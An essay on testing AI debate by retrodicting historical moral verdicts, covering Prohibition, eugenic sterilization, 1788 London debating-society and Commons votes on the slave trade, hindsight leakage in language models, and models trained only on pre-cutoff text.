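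The evidence only partly supports Prohibition's reputation for violence. García-Jimeno (2016), the published version of the study of moral conflict, attributes a 15% rise in the homicide rate to enforcement. Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found no increase in murders on average. Owens explains in an LSE post on the same research, *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014), that bootleggers may well have killed more people while drunks killed fewer. Organized crime also existed before the ban and outlived it. Chicago's gangs, for instance, were already established in gambling and prostitution.

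### Was Prohibition a mistake?

Prohibition counts as a regretted cause because most people think it failed, which is all the definition requires. They may be wrong. Blocker argues that Prohibition partly succeeded as a public health measure, since it lowered drinking and helped to keep it low for a generation. His argument relies partly on the early declines that Dills and Miron attribute to other causes. The infant mortality estimates are better evidence for his conclusion because they come from comparisons between counties.

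On the other side, the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites corrupt officials, overloaded courts and lost tax revenue, and says drinking rose again after its initial fall. Jacks and colleagues report that social scientists have little or no consensus on what Prohibition achieved.

People at the time couldn't agree either. *The Prohibition Issue* (1921), a British commentary, set reports of dangerous home-made spirits and more violent crime against reports of fewer patients in asylums. In *Fiorello LaGuardia on Prohibition* (1926), LaGuardia, a New York congressman who fiercely opposed the ban, told a Senate committee that nobody could judge whether Prohibition was good or bad because nobody had ever enforced it.

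Doubts about the label also appear on online forums. One forum writer chose Prohibition as a test of moral judgment because it had failed, reasoning that people too readily side with causes that won. During the discussion, the writer began to think that the ban might have prevented more violence in the home than bootleggers caused elsewhere.

Reclassifying this one case would change the result of the 20-proposal example. Suppose Prohibition is among the 4 regretted causes that B rejected. If the experimenter moves it to the vindicated list, B favors 6 of 9 vindicated causes and rejects 3 of 4 regretted ones, for 9 correct out of 13. A also gets 9, so B's lead disappears. If the experimenter instead drops Prohibition as unsettled, B leads by 9 to 8 out of 12.

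### What a debate should have caught

If Prohibition was a mistake, the kind of mistake still matters, because a debate could have rejected it for reasons that had nothing to do with morality.

García-Jimeno argues that the main error was factual. People's moral views about drinking changed slowly, if at all, while their beliefs about what a ban would do changed quickly. García-Jimeno built a statistical model of American cities between 1911 and 1936. Residents in the model began with a moral view and an expectation about crime, then revised the expectation as they saw local homicide rates. The model fitted the evidence best if almost everyone had started out far too optimistic, and it fitted much less well if residents did not learn from the homicide rates.

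The study's example is John D. Rockefeller, who had fervently supported Prohibition. He still regarded alcohol as evil, but reluctantly concluded that illegal bars had replaced saloons and that respect for the law had collapsed.

On this account, a good debate in 1917 would have exposed the optimism. The opposing debater could have pointed out that several dry states barely enforced their laws and that a brisk mail-order trade supplied liquor to dry towns. The judge could then have rejected the ban while agreeing with its supporters about the evils of drink, as Lodge did. That would be a success for debate, but we would learn little from it about whether debate can correct a judge who doesn't care what happens to the captives on a slave ship.

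Others think the error was moral, because adults have a right to drink even if a government could stop them without expense or harm. Some opponents said so at the time, especially about beer. If they were right, the debate had to change the judge's view of liberty, and evidence about smuggling was irrelevant. But the same principle would also count against banning other drugs, on which opinion is still divided, so an answer key that treated Prohibition as a violation of liberty would commit its author to a view in that dispute.

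Blocker's account of repeal suggests that there may have been no error in 1917. Voters heard about crime, corruption and overreaching federal power throughout the 1920s, yet in 1928 they elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it. Opinion turned against Prohibition after the economy crashed. Reopening breweries could create jobs, and taxing drink could restore what had been a major source of federal income before the ban. The states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended national Prohibition, on December 5, 1933. In the late 1930s, two fifths of Americans still told pollsters they supported a national ban.

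García-Jimeno and Blocker can't both be right about what mattered most to voters. García-Jimeno's learning model has the advantage of using differences between cities, but Blocker's explanation fits the timing of the 1928 election better. If circumstances changed as much as Blocker thinks, a judge could reasonably have supported Prohibition in 1917 and repeal in 1933.

The repeal of Prohibition in 1933 is a vindicated cause, so it is useful to test alongside the original proposal of 1917. A protocol that favors every change will judge repeal correctly and the original proposal incorrectly, and one that rejects every change will do the reverse. Only a protocol that responds to something in the arguments can match the usual verdicts on both.

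The wording of the question put to the judge also needs care. The committee report that recommended the amendment to the House insisted that the only issue was whether to let the states decide. Many voters expected light beer to stay legal. The Volstead Act, which Congress drafted after ratification, astonished the brewers by banning any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol. A judge might sensibly have approved of letting the states vote and of banning whiskey, but rejected the Volstead Act.

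### Eugenic sterilization

Far fewer people now defend eugenic sterilization, so it is a more stable example of a regretted cause. Eugenics was the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907, and about 30 states eventually had one. Under these laws, officials sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of them against their will.

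The supporters included many people who saw themselves as progressive and scientific, such as David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, and the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger. In Britain, Winston Churchill favored sterilization when he was home secretary. A judge who trusted educated opinion would have had little reason to object.

The United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Virginia wanted to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, and claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feebleminded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Like Kenyon's comparison of the saloon to slavery, Holmes's argument relied on a cause that the audience already accepted.

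*Buck v. Bell* was hardly a debate, although it had the form of one before a panel of judges, and the wrong side won easily. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilize her. He called no witnesses and left the state's claims about her family largely unchallenged. Buck's daughter later made the honor roll at school, which casts doubt on those claims. AI debate depends on each side gaining when it exposes the other's falsehoods, and Buck's lawyer had no such incentive. The case shows how badly an adversarial process can go with a sham opponent, but it is poor evidence about what an honest contest would have achieved.

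Britain had something closer to one. In 1912 the government introduced a Mental Deficiency Bill that would have made it a crime to marry a person classed as mentally defective and let the authorities detain some people specifically to stop them having children. Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal member of Parliament, fought the bill line by line, and the writer G. K. Chesterton campaigned against eugenics outside Parliament. The government withdrew the bill and introduced a new version in 1913 without either provision.

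Only three members voted against the final version. The Mental Deficiency Act didn't authorize sterilization, but it let the authorities confine people in institutions, and they confined tens of thousands over the following decades. Open opposition had removed the most explicitly eugenic parts of the proposal without stopping the rest. An experimenter could count this as a success or a failure for debate, depending on the question, because Wedgwood's side won on the marriage ban but lost on the Act. In 1931 the House of Commons refused, by 167 votes to 89, even to consider a bill for voluntary sterilization.

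The case for sterilization also combined factual and moral errors. Its supporters were wrong about how people inherit low intelligence, and they thought the state was entitled to operate on people without their consent. An experimenter could separate the two errors by having both debaters accept the period's claims about heredity. The debater opposing sterilization would then have to persuade the judge that Carrie Buck had a right to refuse even if Virginia's doctors were correct about her family.

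### The causes nobody remembers

People remember Prohibition and sterilization because of schools, films and court cases. Most old proposals have not had that exposure. Around 1830, Americans sent Congress hundreds of petitions demanding that the post office stop moving mail on Sundays. The petitioners believed the nation was breaking a commandment, while their opponents saw a threat to religious freedom. Congress refused, but in 1912 it closed post offices on Sundays after a campaign that also involved postal workers who wanted a day off. Few people today have an opinion about who was right in 1830.

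Someone listing past causes from memory also tends to leave some out because opinion on them is still divided. Victorian campaigners tried to ban all experiments on live animals, and followers of the economist Henry George wanted to replace other taxes with a tax on land. Both proposals still have serious supporters and opponents. Someone sampling from a register of petitions would keep finding causes like these.

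These omissions matter because the moral questions people want AI debate to help with are also unsettled, unlike the question of whether slavery was wrong. A protocol that does well on cases where opinion has converged may still do badly on cases where the considerations are more evenly balanced, and testing it on the 13 settled proposals in the example can't show whether it does.

They don't even guarantee that B is better than A over the full list of 20. Suppose B favors 3 of the 7 unsettled causes and rejects 4, while A, which never weighs arguments, favors all 7 as usual. The protocols disagree only about those 4. If people later come to approve of all 4, A gains 4 correct verdicts that B misses, and B's lead of 2 on the settled cases becomes a deficit of 2 overall.

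## One year of real debates: London, 1788

In the 1780s, several London societies held weekly debates for paying audiences, who usually voted at the end. The subjects ranged from ghosts to the death penalty, and some of the questions, such as whether to end the slave trade and whether to let women vote, would suit a retrodiction test. The votes are direct evidence of how people of the time decided after hearing both sides, though they can't show how AI debaters would have fared.

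The historian Donna Andrew collected the societies' notices from 1776 to 1799, almost entirely from newspapers. The managers who chose the questions couldn't know which causes would win, so her collection avoids one problem with listing past causes from memory. The notices for 1788 are especially useful because the political campaign against the slave trade had begun only the year before.

### The audience and the vote

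According to Andrew's *Introduction* (British History Online, 1994), an older debating club drew perhaps 40 to 100 spectators, while meetings after 1779 drew between 400 and 1,200. Managers ran the societies for profit, and seven advertised in 1788. One satirist complained that they jumbled together "wits, lawyers, politicians and mechanics", but the president of the Westminster Forum boasted of an earl, an alderman and several clergymen among his speakers. Women attended and sometimes spoke, though *The Times* thought they would be better employed at their needlework. Most of what we know about the audiences comes from people who were mocking the societies or selling tickets to the debates.

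After the speeches, the chairman called for a show of hands and judged which side had more. His judgment could be disputed. At the Mitre Tavern in January 1786, according to British History Online, much of the audience disagreed with the chairman's reading of the hands, and the room was so crowded that the managers declined to announce a result. At the Westminster Forum in February 1789, opponents of the government demanded a proper count after many government supporters had gone home, and the chair refused. The following month, British History Online records, the Forum resolved that women would vote in future, so presumably they had not voted before.

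Nobody in the London halls assigned speakers to sides or guaranteed each side equal time. In February 1791 a party of Calvinists arrived early for a debate on rival doctrines of salvation. They spoke one after another for most of the evening, left no time for the closing reply, and demanded a vote. The managers postponed the decision and announced new rules, which British History Online reproduces: most speakers would get ten minutes, and two speakers of the same opinion could not follow each other. The audience then voted against the Calvinists. AI debate has fixed turns from the start, so a bad verdict from a London hall may show only that the debate was badly run.

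### What the advertisements leave out

Andrew usually found the result of a debate in the society's advertisement for the following week. British History Online's *London debates* (1994) has 152 numbered entries for 1788. Five are letters or comments about the societies, and the other 147 announce meetings. Only 52 of those 147 report a decision. Some of the rest announce early evenings in debates that went on for weeks, but many questions have no known result. In December, for example, a society at Capel Court debated whether Britain should tolerate slavery in any of its dominions, and no verdict survives.

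The surviving results should be read with some caution. In 1786 Coachmakers Hall announced that it couldn't tell which of two characters the audience had condemned, and three weeks later reported an "evident majority" against one of them. In September 1788 it asked whether the politician Charles James Fox had brought honor or disgrace on himself, and reported that the audience had decided "in the negative", which doesn't answer the question. The managers also exaggerated. A notice from February 1788 claimed that no woman had ever before spoken in a debating society, although Andrew describes a society in 1780 at which only women could speak.

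### Two votes on the slave trade

That notice came from the School of Eloquence, near the Haymarket in Westminster. The society had asked whether justice, Christianity, policy or humanity could justify the slave trade. On the first evening several speakers defended the trade, and an African man spoke against it from his own experience. On February 20, after the woman's speech, the audience voted against the trade.

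Fifteen days later, a debate at Coachmakers Hall, in the commercial City of London, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The hall's managers had asked whether a law totally abolishing the trade would be consistent with Britain's political and commercial interests. The debate took five evenings. On the second, most speakers seemed to favor abolition, but on March 6 the majority voted that such a law would be inconsistent with those interests.

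Someone could have voted with the majority both times. A person who thought the trade both cruel and profitable could condemn it on moral grounds while admitting that abolition would be expensive. The second question also specified total abolition, so people who wanted to regulate the trade or phase it out could vote no. The two questions overlap, because "policy" meant roughly what was prudent for the country. But the School of Eloquence took a single vote on all four grounds, so we can't tell what its audience thought about policy alone.

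The majority at Coachmakers Hall may have been right about the question put to it. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, reports that almost all historians now date the decline of the West Indian economy to the nineteenth century. The 1790s were a boom time for sugar, and the historian Seymour Drescher called the eventual abolition of the slave trade "econocide". A scorer who checked the March vote only against the answer that Britain should have abolished the trade would still mark it as an error.

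The hall's later votes went the other way. In September 1788 its audience decided that nobody who defended the slave trade could be a real friend to constitutional liberty. In May 1789 a group of merchants had the hall debate whether abolition would be a mistaken kindness that injured the country, and the audience was almost unanimous for abolition. Two years later the managers asked a question close to that of March 1788, whether abolition or continuance would do more for Britain's commercial interests and national dignity, and this time the audience was almost unanimous for abolition.

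Three years of argument may have changed people's minds about the economics, or the audience may have changed because defenders of the trade stopped buying tickets. The 2024 article *An Absurd Rage for Public Speaking*, about an anonymous woman who spoke at several of these debates, treats the societies as important places for abolitionists to campaign. In January 1792 the doorkeeper at Coachmakers Hall was handing out a free pamphlet at the request of members of an abolitionist committee. A week later, according to British History Online, nearly 600 people voted almost unanimously that the British had a duty to give up West Indian produce until the trade ended.

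### Counting the year's proposals

Using the whole year as a test requires judging which of the 52 decisions concern a proposal. The count below includes a decision if it favored or opposed changing the law, an institution's rules, or a disputed public custom. It leaves out verdicts on politicians, religious doctrine, courtship and family life, which make up most of the year's decisions. When a question took several evenings, only the final vote counts. Separate questions about the same cause count separately. The last column gives present opinion in Britain.

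| Date | Society | Proposal | Audience | Present opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Westminster Forum | End the death penalty except for murder | Against | Vindicated |
| January 30 | School of Eloquence | Give up boxing | For | Unsettled |
| February 20 | School of Eloquence | Reject the slave trade as unjustifiable | For | Vindicated |
| March 6 | Coachmakers Hall | Abolish the slave trade totally | Against | Vindicated |
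| March 17 | La Belle Assemblée | Let women earn degrees, vote and sit in Parliament | For | Vindicated |
| May 22 | Coachmakers Hall | Give Catholics the same liberties as Methodists and some other Protestants | For | Vindicated |
| September 10 | School of Eloquence | Accept women's campaigning in elections | For | Vindicated |
| September 25 | Coachmakers Hall | Reject the slave trade as contrary to liberty | For | Vindicated |
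| October 29 | School of Eloquence | Give up dueling over a woman's honor | Against | Vindicated |
| November 6 | Coachmakers Hall | Give people of every religion equal liberty | Against | Vindicated |
| December 29 | Capel Court | Let women learn the Freemasons' secrets | Against | Unsettled |

That makes 11 votes on 8 causes. Nine of the votes were on vindicated causes, two were on unsettled ones, and none were on regretted ones. The audiences favored the vindicated cause in 5 of the 9 votes, or 56%. Flipping a coin would do at least that well half the time, and a judge who approved every change would have scored 9 out of 9. Without votes on regretted causes, we can roughly estimate the audiences' sensitivity but not their specificity.

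Several of the labels are debatable. The Westminster Forum's managers asked whether any crime except murder deserved death, so a man who would hang only traitors and murderers had to vote the same way as one who would hang pickpockets. Some people today would execute terrorists, so a scorer could reasonably call the question unsettled. A 1786 debate at Coachmakers Hall had shown how much the wording mattered in debates about capital punishment. The audience was asked to compare slavery abroad with the frequency of public executions at home, and decided almost unanimously that the executions were the greater disgrace.

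The vote for women's rights is also weaker evidence than it looks. La Belle Assemblée met under the patronage of "several Ladies of Distinction", charged half a crown, and let women speak in veils. Its notice praised the debate's wit and pleasantry, so some of the audience may have been voting in fun. Two years earlier, the New Westminster Forum's audience had decided that it was just to exclude women from voting and from "the Senate". In December 1788, Coachmakers Hall decided that women couldn't acquire as much wisdom and knowledge as men.

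On religion, too, the result depended on what the managers asked. In May, they compared Catholics with Methodists and other Protestants who already had more freedom, and the audience agreed that excluding Catholics was disgraceful. In November, they asked about equal liberty for everyone, and the audience refused it. Coachmakers Hall in 1786 and a society in Surrey in 1787 had both voted to give equal privileges to Protestants outside the Church of England but not to Catholics (British History Online records the Surrey vote). A question that covered every religion gave opponents of Catholic equality a reason to vote no, though opinion may also have hardened over the summer.

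Adding other years wouldn't easily supply the missing regretted causes. In January 1786, the audience at Coachmakers Hall voted almost unanimously to tax old bachelors and spend the money on dowries for young women. Most people today would probably find the idea silly, but few have considered it, so it belongs with the unsettled causes. The audience didn't approve every change put to it. Later that year, it rejected by a very large majority a proposal to make unmarried men marry the women they had seduced.

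The debates produced one clear failure on a question of fact. In September 1789 the City Debates, a debating society, asked whether animal magnetism, a supposed method of healing through an invisible force, rested on sound science. Dr. Yeldall, a practitioner, gave a speech and demonstrated his apparatus, and the audience almost unanimously declared the practice sound. The following month the Westminster Forum voted against practitioners of animal magnetism. The City Debates notice describes no reply to Yeldall's demonstration, so the audience may have heard much less against the practice than for it.

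### The same cause in the House of Commons

Members of Parliament were judging the slave trade in the same years. In May 1788, the Commons agreed only to consider the subject in the next session, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*. That summer Parliament passed a law limiting how many captives a ship could carry. The abolitionist William Wilberforce then repeatedly brought the question to a vote. The figures up to 1796 come from Mullen, the 1804 vote from Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*, and the 1807 vote from UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

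| Date | Question before the Commons | For the measure | Against or for delay | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1791 | Abolition | 88 | 163 | 35% |
| April 1792 | Gradual abolition | 230 | 85 | 73% |
| 1794 | Ending the British trade to foreign colonies | 56 | 38 | 60% |
| February 1795 | Abolition from January 1796 | 61 | 78 | 44% |
| February 1796 | Permission to introduce an abolition bill | 93 | 67 | 58% |
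| March 1796 | Final approval of the same bill | 70 | 74 | 49% |
| 1804 | Abolition bill | 69 | 36 | 66% |
| February 1807 | Abolition bill | 283 | 16 | 95% |

The House of Lords blocked the abolition bills of 1794 and 1804 even though the Commons had passed them. By 1805, abolition bills had failed eleven times in fifteen years.

The jump between 1791 and 1792 was due in large part to the word "gradually". Wilberforce moved that the trade ought to be abolished, and Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word. The Commons accepted the amendment by 193 votes to 125 and then passed the amended motion easily. Stephen Fuller, who represented Jamaica's interests in London, believed his side would have won if Dundas had not intervened.

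But members who voted for gradual abolition did not all want the same thing. Sir Adam Fergusson, a member of Parliament who owned a Jamaican estate, was broadly satisfied with the motion because he expected the enslaved population to sustain itself once planters had enough enslaved women. He later voted against abolition. The abolitionists' London committee called the gradual version an inadequate remedy. Dundas's biographers tend to credit him with easing abolition through Parliament, while Mullen argues, mainly from Dundas's later conduct and his dealings with the planters, that he helped to delay it. If a scorer records April 1792 as a vote against the slave trade, the count will include some people who hoped to prolong it.

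Support also fell after 1792, so a later date would not always have given a more favorable verdict. Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and opponents associated abolition with the revolution. In 1796 the Commons voted for the abolition bill on February 18, March 3 and March 7, then rejected it on March 15 by 74 votes to 70. The bill would have passed if three of the 74 had voted the other way. Dundas had argued against it in the final debate, but the number of votes cast also varied, from 95 on March 3 to 160 on February 18.

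Judges could disagree at almost the same moment. The Commons rejected abolition by nearly two to one in April 1791, and the audience at Coachmakers Hall backed it almost unanimously in May. About 60 members of the Commons in the early 1790s had connections to the West Indies, roughly twice the number of committed abolitionists. Someone who simulates "a judge from 1791" has to choose between a member with money in sugar and a Londoner who paid to hear the trade condemned, and that choice may settle the verdict before the debate begins.

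### Twelve versions of one case

An experimenter who wants a good score can take advantage of all this, perhaps without meaning to, even in the small 1788 sample. Two of the six vindicated causes, the slave trade and religious equality, produced votes in both directions. If the experimenter keeps one vote per cause, the score is 4 out of 6 with the favorable votes on those two causes and 2 out of 6 with the unfavorable ones.

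With simulated judges the experimenter can generate as many votes as he likes. For the slave trade, he might try three wordings:

- whether anything can justify the trade
- whether total abolition would suit the country's interests
- whether Parliament should abolish the trade gradually

He could set each debate in 1788 or 1792, before a paying audience or the House of Commons. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of one case. Suppose each version has a 30% chance of producing a verdict against the trade, and that the versions are independent. The chance that all twelve fail is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, so the chance that at least one passes is

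1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 99%.

If the experimenter reports only the version that passed, a method that usually fails will look successful. Someone hoping to discredit debate could even more easily report only a version that failed, since at least one of the twelve versions is almost certain to fail.

Real versions would not be independent. The same debaters would reuse their best arguments, and a judge who thought the trade monstrous would tend to vote against it however the question was phrased. If all twelve versions always gave the same result, the chance of at least one pass would stay at 30%. If only wording affected the result, there would in effect be three versions, and the chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The London and Commons votes suggest that wording, date and audience can all matter, but there are too few votes to show how strongly the versions' results would be linked.

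The advantage grows over a whole list of cases. If there are 8 vindicated causes and each version of a case has a 30% chance of passing, an experimenter who chose one version of each case in advance would expect about 2.4 passes. Searching three independent versions of each case for a pass would raise that to about 5.3, and searching twelve would raise it to about 7.9.

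## When debaters and judges already know how it turned out

The Londoners who voted on the slave trade in 1788 didn't know that Parliament would ban it nineteen years later. A present-day AI model's training data covers the ban and includes two centuries of writing that condemns the trade. If the model plays a judge from 1788 and votes for abolition, its vote may depend more on that training than on what the debaters said. Leakage occurs when knowledge or attitudes from after the date of the case reach the debaters or the judge.

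### Hindsight in people

People also have trouble setting later knowledge aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about unfamiliar historical events, including an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to *Hindsight bias*, a page on the forum LessWrong, five groups read the same account and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told four of the groups that one outcome had really happened, a different one for each group, and told the fifth group nothing.

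Students who had heard an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not. MediaCat's *I knew it all along* reports an average difference of about 11%, and that a few students who had heard an outcome called it the only possible one.

Fischhoff's further experiments are closer to the judge's task in a retrodiction test. He told some participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and others to give the answers they would expect from people who didn't know it. Both groups still overestimated the outcome's probability.

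FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. In 2025, Seda and colleagues failed to reproduce the 1975 findings. The bias may therefore be smaller or less general than Fischhoff's results suggest. But his students had learned the outcome only minutes earlier. Most people judging the slave trade today have known its outcome since school, so they probably find it harder to ignore.

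### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers who use AI for forecasting often test models on past events, because they can score the answers immediately. They tell the model to reason as if it were an earlier date, much as an experimenter would tell an AI judge to reason as if it were 1788.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how well this works. They gave three models 1,942 yes-or-no questions whose answers had become known before the models' training ended. They split each model's explanation into separate claims and looked up when each claim became public. They also estimated how much each claim had affected the prediction, by having the model predict again with different combinations of claims in view. The leakage rate is

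Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the effect of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public after the permitted date and 0 if it did not. If an explanation rests on three claims with effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the claim with an effect of 0.3 is too late, the rate is 30%.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
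| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Instruction and date-filtered web search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Date-filtered search and claim checking | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Searching made leakage worse. The search engine was supposed to return only old pages, but websites often carry wrong dates or change after publication. Claim checking removes claims that are too late, and the model then makes its final prediction from the rest. On another 827 questions, whose answers became known only after the models' training, the plain instruction produced leakage of only 0.2–0.6%. The models couldn't have remembered those answers, so most of the leakage in the top row presumably came from memory.

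Leakage on some tasks was far above these averages. In one, Qwen3.5-35B ranked companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only what people knew on December 1, 2019, before anyone had heard of COVID-19. With the instruction alone, its leakage rate was 26.0% and its score was 0.704, on a scale where a ranking unrelated to the truth gets 0.5. Claim checking cut the leakage to 12.2% and the score to 0.613. When the model predicted the salaries in 137 basketball contracts, leakage under the plain instruction reached 58.5%, since the press had widely reported the real figures. On Supreme Court cases, halving the leakage hardly changed the model's accuracy, because it could already draw on plenty of earlier case law.

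A famous moral dispute is probably like the basketball contracts. Its outcome appears in many texts, and a model that has memorized the outcome can give it without using the arguments.

Zhang and Stadie (*TEMPO*, 2026) tried to train models to leave out knowledge from after a given date. They argue that erasing knowledge wouldn't work, because the same fact can be fair evidence for one date and a leak for another. For example, the 1807 slave trade ban belongs in a debate set in 1833 about freeing the people enslaved in the colonies, but not in a debate set in 1788.

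During TEMPO training, the model writes several answers to each question. If any of them contains a claim from after the permitted date, each answer earns a reward of exp(−0.5*n*), where *n* is its number of late claims. An answer with no late claims earns 1, an answer with one earns 0.61, and an answer with two earns 0.37. The reward depends on accuracy only when every answer in the group is clean. Across three tasks and two models, leakage fell from 2.1–12.7% with the instruction alone to 0.6–3.7% after training. (These rates count all claims equally, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

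Even a leakage rate of zero wouldn't rule out recall, because both measures cover only the claims a model writes down. After TEMPO training, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.630 on the pandemic share rankings, while the original model scored 0.497 on rankings from a period after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie interpret the difference as skill in using older evidence. But the model may also have recalled which companies did well in the pandemic and picked older facts that supported the same ranking. An AI debater arguing about the slave trade could likewise pick the arguments that later generations found convincing from the eighteenth-century pamphlets in its training data, and all its citations would still have acceptable dates.

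### Why leaked attitudes are harder to find

A checker can easily catch a debater who mentions the 1807 ban in a debate set in 1788. A date check would rightly pass the claim that an African's liberty is worth as much as a Londoner's, because people were already making that claim in 1788. But the weight the judge gives it may come from a later period. A modern model may treat the claim as decisive because in most of its training text the claim is assumed to be true, and the transcript would contain no anachronism.

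Zhang and colleagues' definition treats timeless truths as if people had always known them. That is sensible for arithmetic, but a checker that also classed moral principles as timeless would never flag one as leaked.

To detect a leaked attitude, an experimenter would need to know how much weight people of the period gave the claim. Votes like those in the London debating halls help somewhat, but regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s. An experimenter with good evidence of how people in 1788 weighed such claims would also have much less need for a simulated judge.

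Asking experts whether a simulated judge sounds authentic may not work either. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, gave two literature scholars 10 real Victorian passages and 10 from a model trained only on texts from 1800–1875. In 9 of their 20 combined judgments of the real passages, the scholars called the passage machine-made. One rejected a passage by Charles Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like the 1990s. Two readers are too few for a reliable error rate, and they were judging prose rather than morals, but moral attitudes are probably no easier to date than phrases.

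### Models that stop at a date

A more thorough remedy is a time-bounded model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a modern model, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed. *ProgressGym*'s century models aren't time-bounded, because they began as modern models.

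Göttlich and colleagues are building Ranke-4B, a family of time-bounded models, and daily.dev lists their cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another such model, TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie. Size matters because larger models are generally more capable, and the last column of the table matters because a modern teacher can pass on modern attitudes.

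| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Modern AI in conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | None, according to its developers' account of using only pre-cutoff texts |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Claude Opus wrote some of the questions, and AI judges selected examples |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice chats |

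Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from their texts, then tested TypewriterLM for leaks. They measured how well it predicted the wording of short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its predictions got worse for events around and after 1913, while those of a modern model, Llama 3.1, did not. They also described events to the model and asked it to explain each one and give its year. One version trained for conversation got both right for only one of the 1,168 events after the cutoff (0.1%).

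That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the same version managed only 6.2% for events before the cutoff. A model that recalls so little of its intended training text won't reveal much of any later text that leaked in. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. Some catalogs date a journal by its first issue, so the training text included later volumes of journals founded before 1913. Such a leak matters if the model is to judge moral questions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked without their tests detecting it.

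TypewriterLM was taught to converse using example answers that could contain only words from a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, people checked them afterward, and AI judges helped decide which examples to keep. A judge that preferred fair-minded passages could shift the model's outlook without adding any modern words.

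Talkie is more capable and has better-known leaks. Luo and colleagues found that it could explain and date 34.5% of events from before its cutoff. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but Talkie still contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* explains that old books can pick up new prefaces and footnotes, and that library catalogs sometimes give the wrong date. The Decoder also reports that Talkie answered no when a user asked whether a second world war was coming, despite containing information about that war, so one such answer is poor evidence that nothing has leaked.

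Talkie's conversation training began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored its answers, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably made its behavior anachronistic. After this training, a smaller version answered in listicles. If the scoring can teach a model to write lists, it could presumably also teach it modern moral reasoning, which would be much harder to spot. The team hopes eventually to use historical models as the judges.

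The team's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation. An experimenter could have both models judge the same debate to see how much later text changes the verdict. The comparison would be rough because old books are full of scanning errors, so the models also differ in the quality of their training text.

Göttlich explained in a Hacker News exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that, to limit leakage, the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible. During training, the team also checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it. Göttlich and colleagues report that time-bounded models reproduce the moral judgments of their period more reliably. This is plausible, but checking it requires a record of what people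 thought at the time.

*Time Machine Experiments*, which used Talkie, suggests one way to get such a record. The experiment turned 12 moral questions from old surveys into unfinished sentences for Talkie to complete. One came from a 1936 poll that asked whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. The purpose was to study people today, so 121 people predicted Talkie's answers and 119 predicted a modern model's. But someone could also compare Talkie's answers with the original poll results. The earliest of those polls came six years after Talkie's texts end, though, and opinion may have changed during the Depression.

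### The date on the label

None of these models could stand in for a judge from 1788. All of them, including the Victorian model that Grigorian and Yaghoobian built, were trained on texts from after the 1807 ban. TypewriterLM's collection goes back to 1700, but most of its text is from the nineteenth century, so a version that stopped in 1788 would have far less training text. Later cases are more practical. A model with a 1913 cutoff could judge Prohibition in 1917 or *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, and Talkie could judge the repeal of Prohibition in 1933.

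A cutoff date limits how recent a model's training texts are, but the model may still answer as if the present were much earlier. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 copies of Talkie were asked what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In one reply, James Buchanan was president and Abraham Lincoln was likely to succeed him. A model that answers as if it were 1860 is poorly suited to judge whether to repeal a ban that began in 1920.

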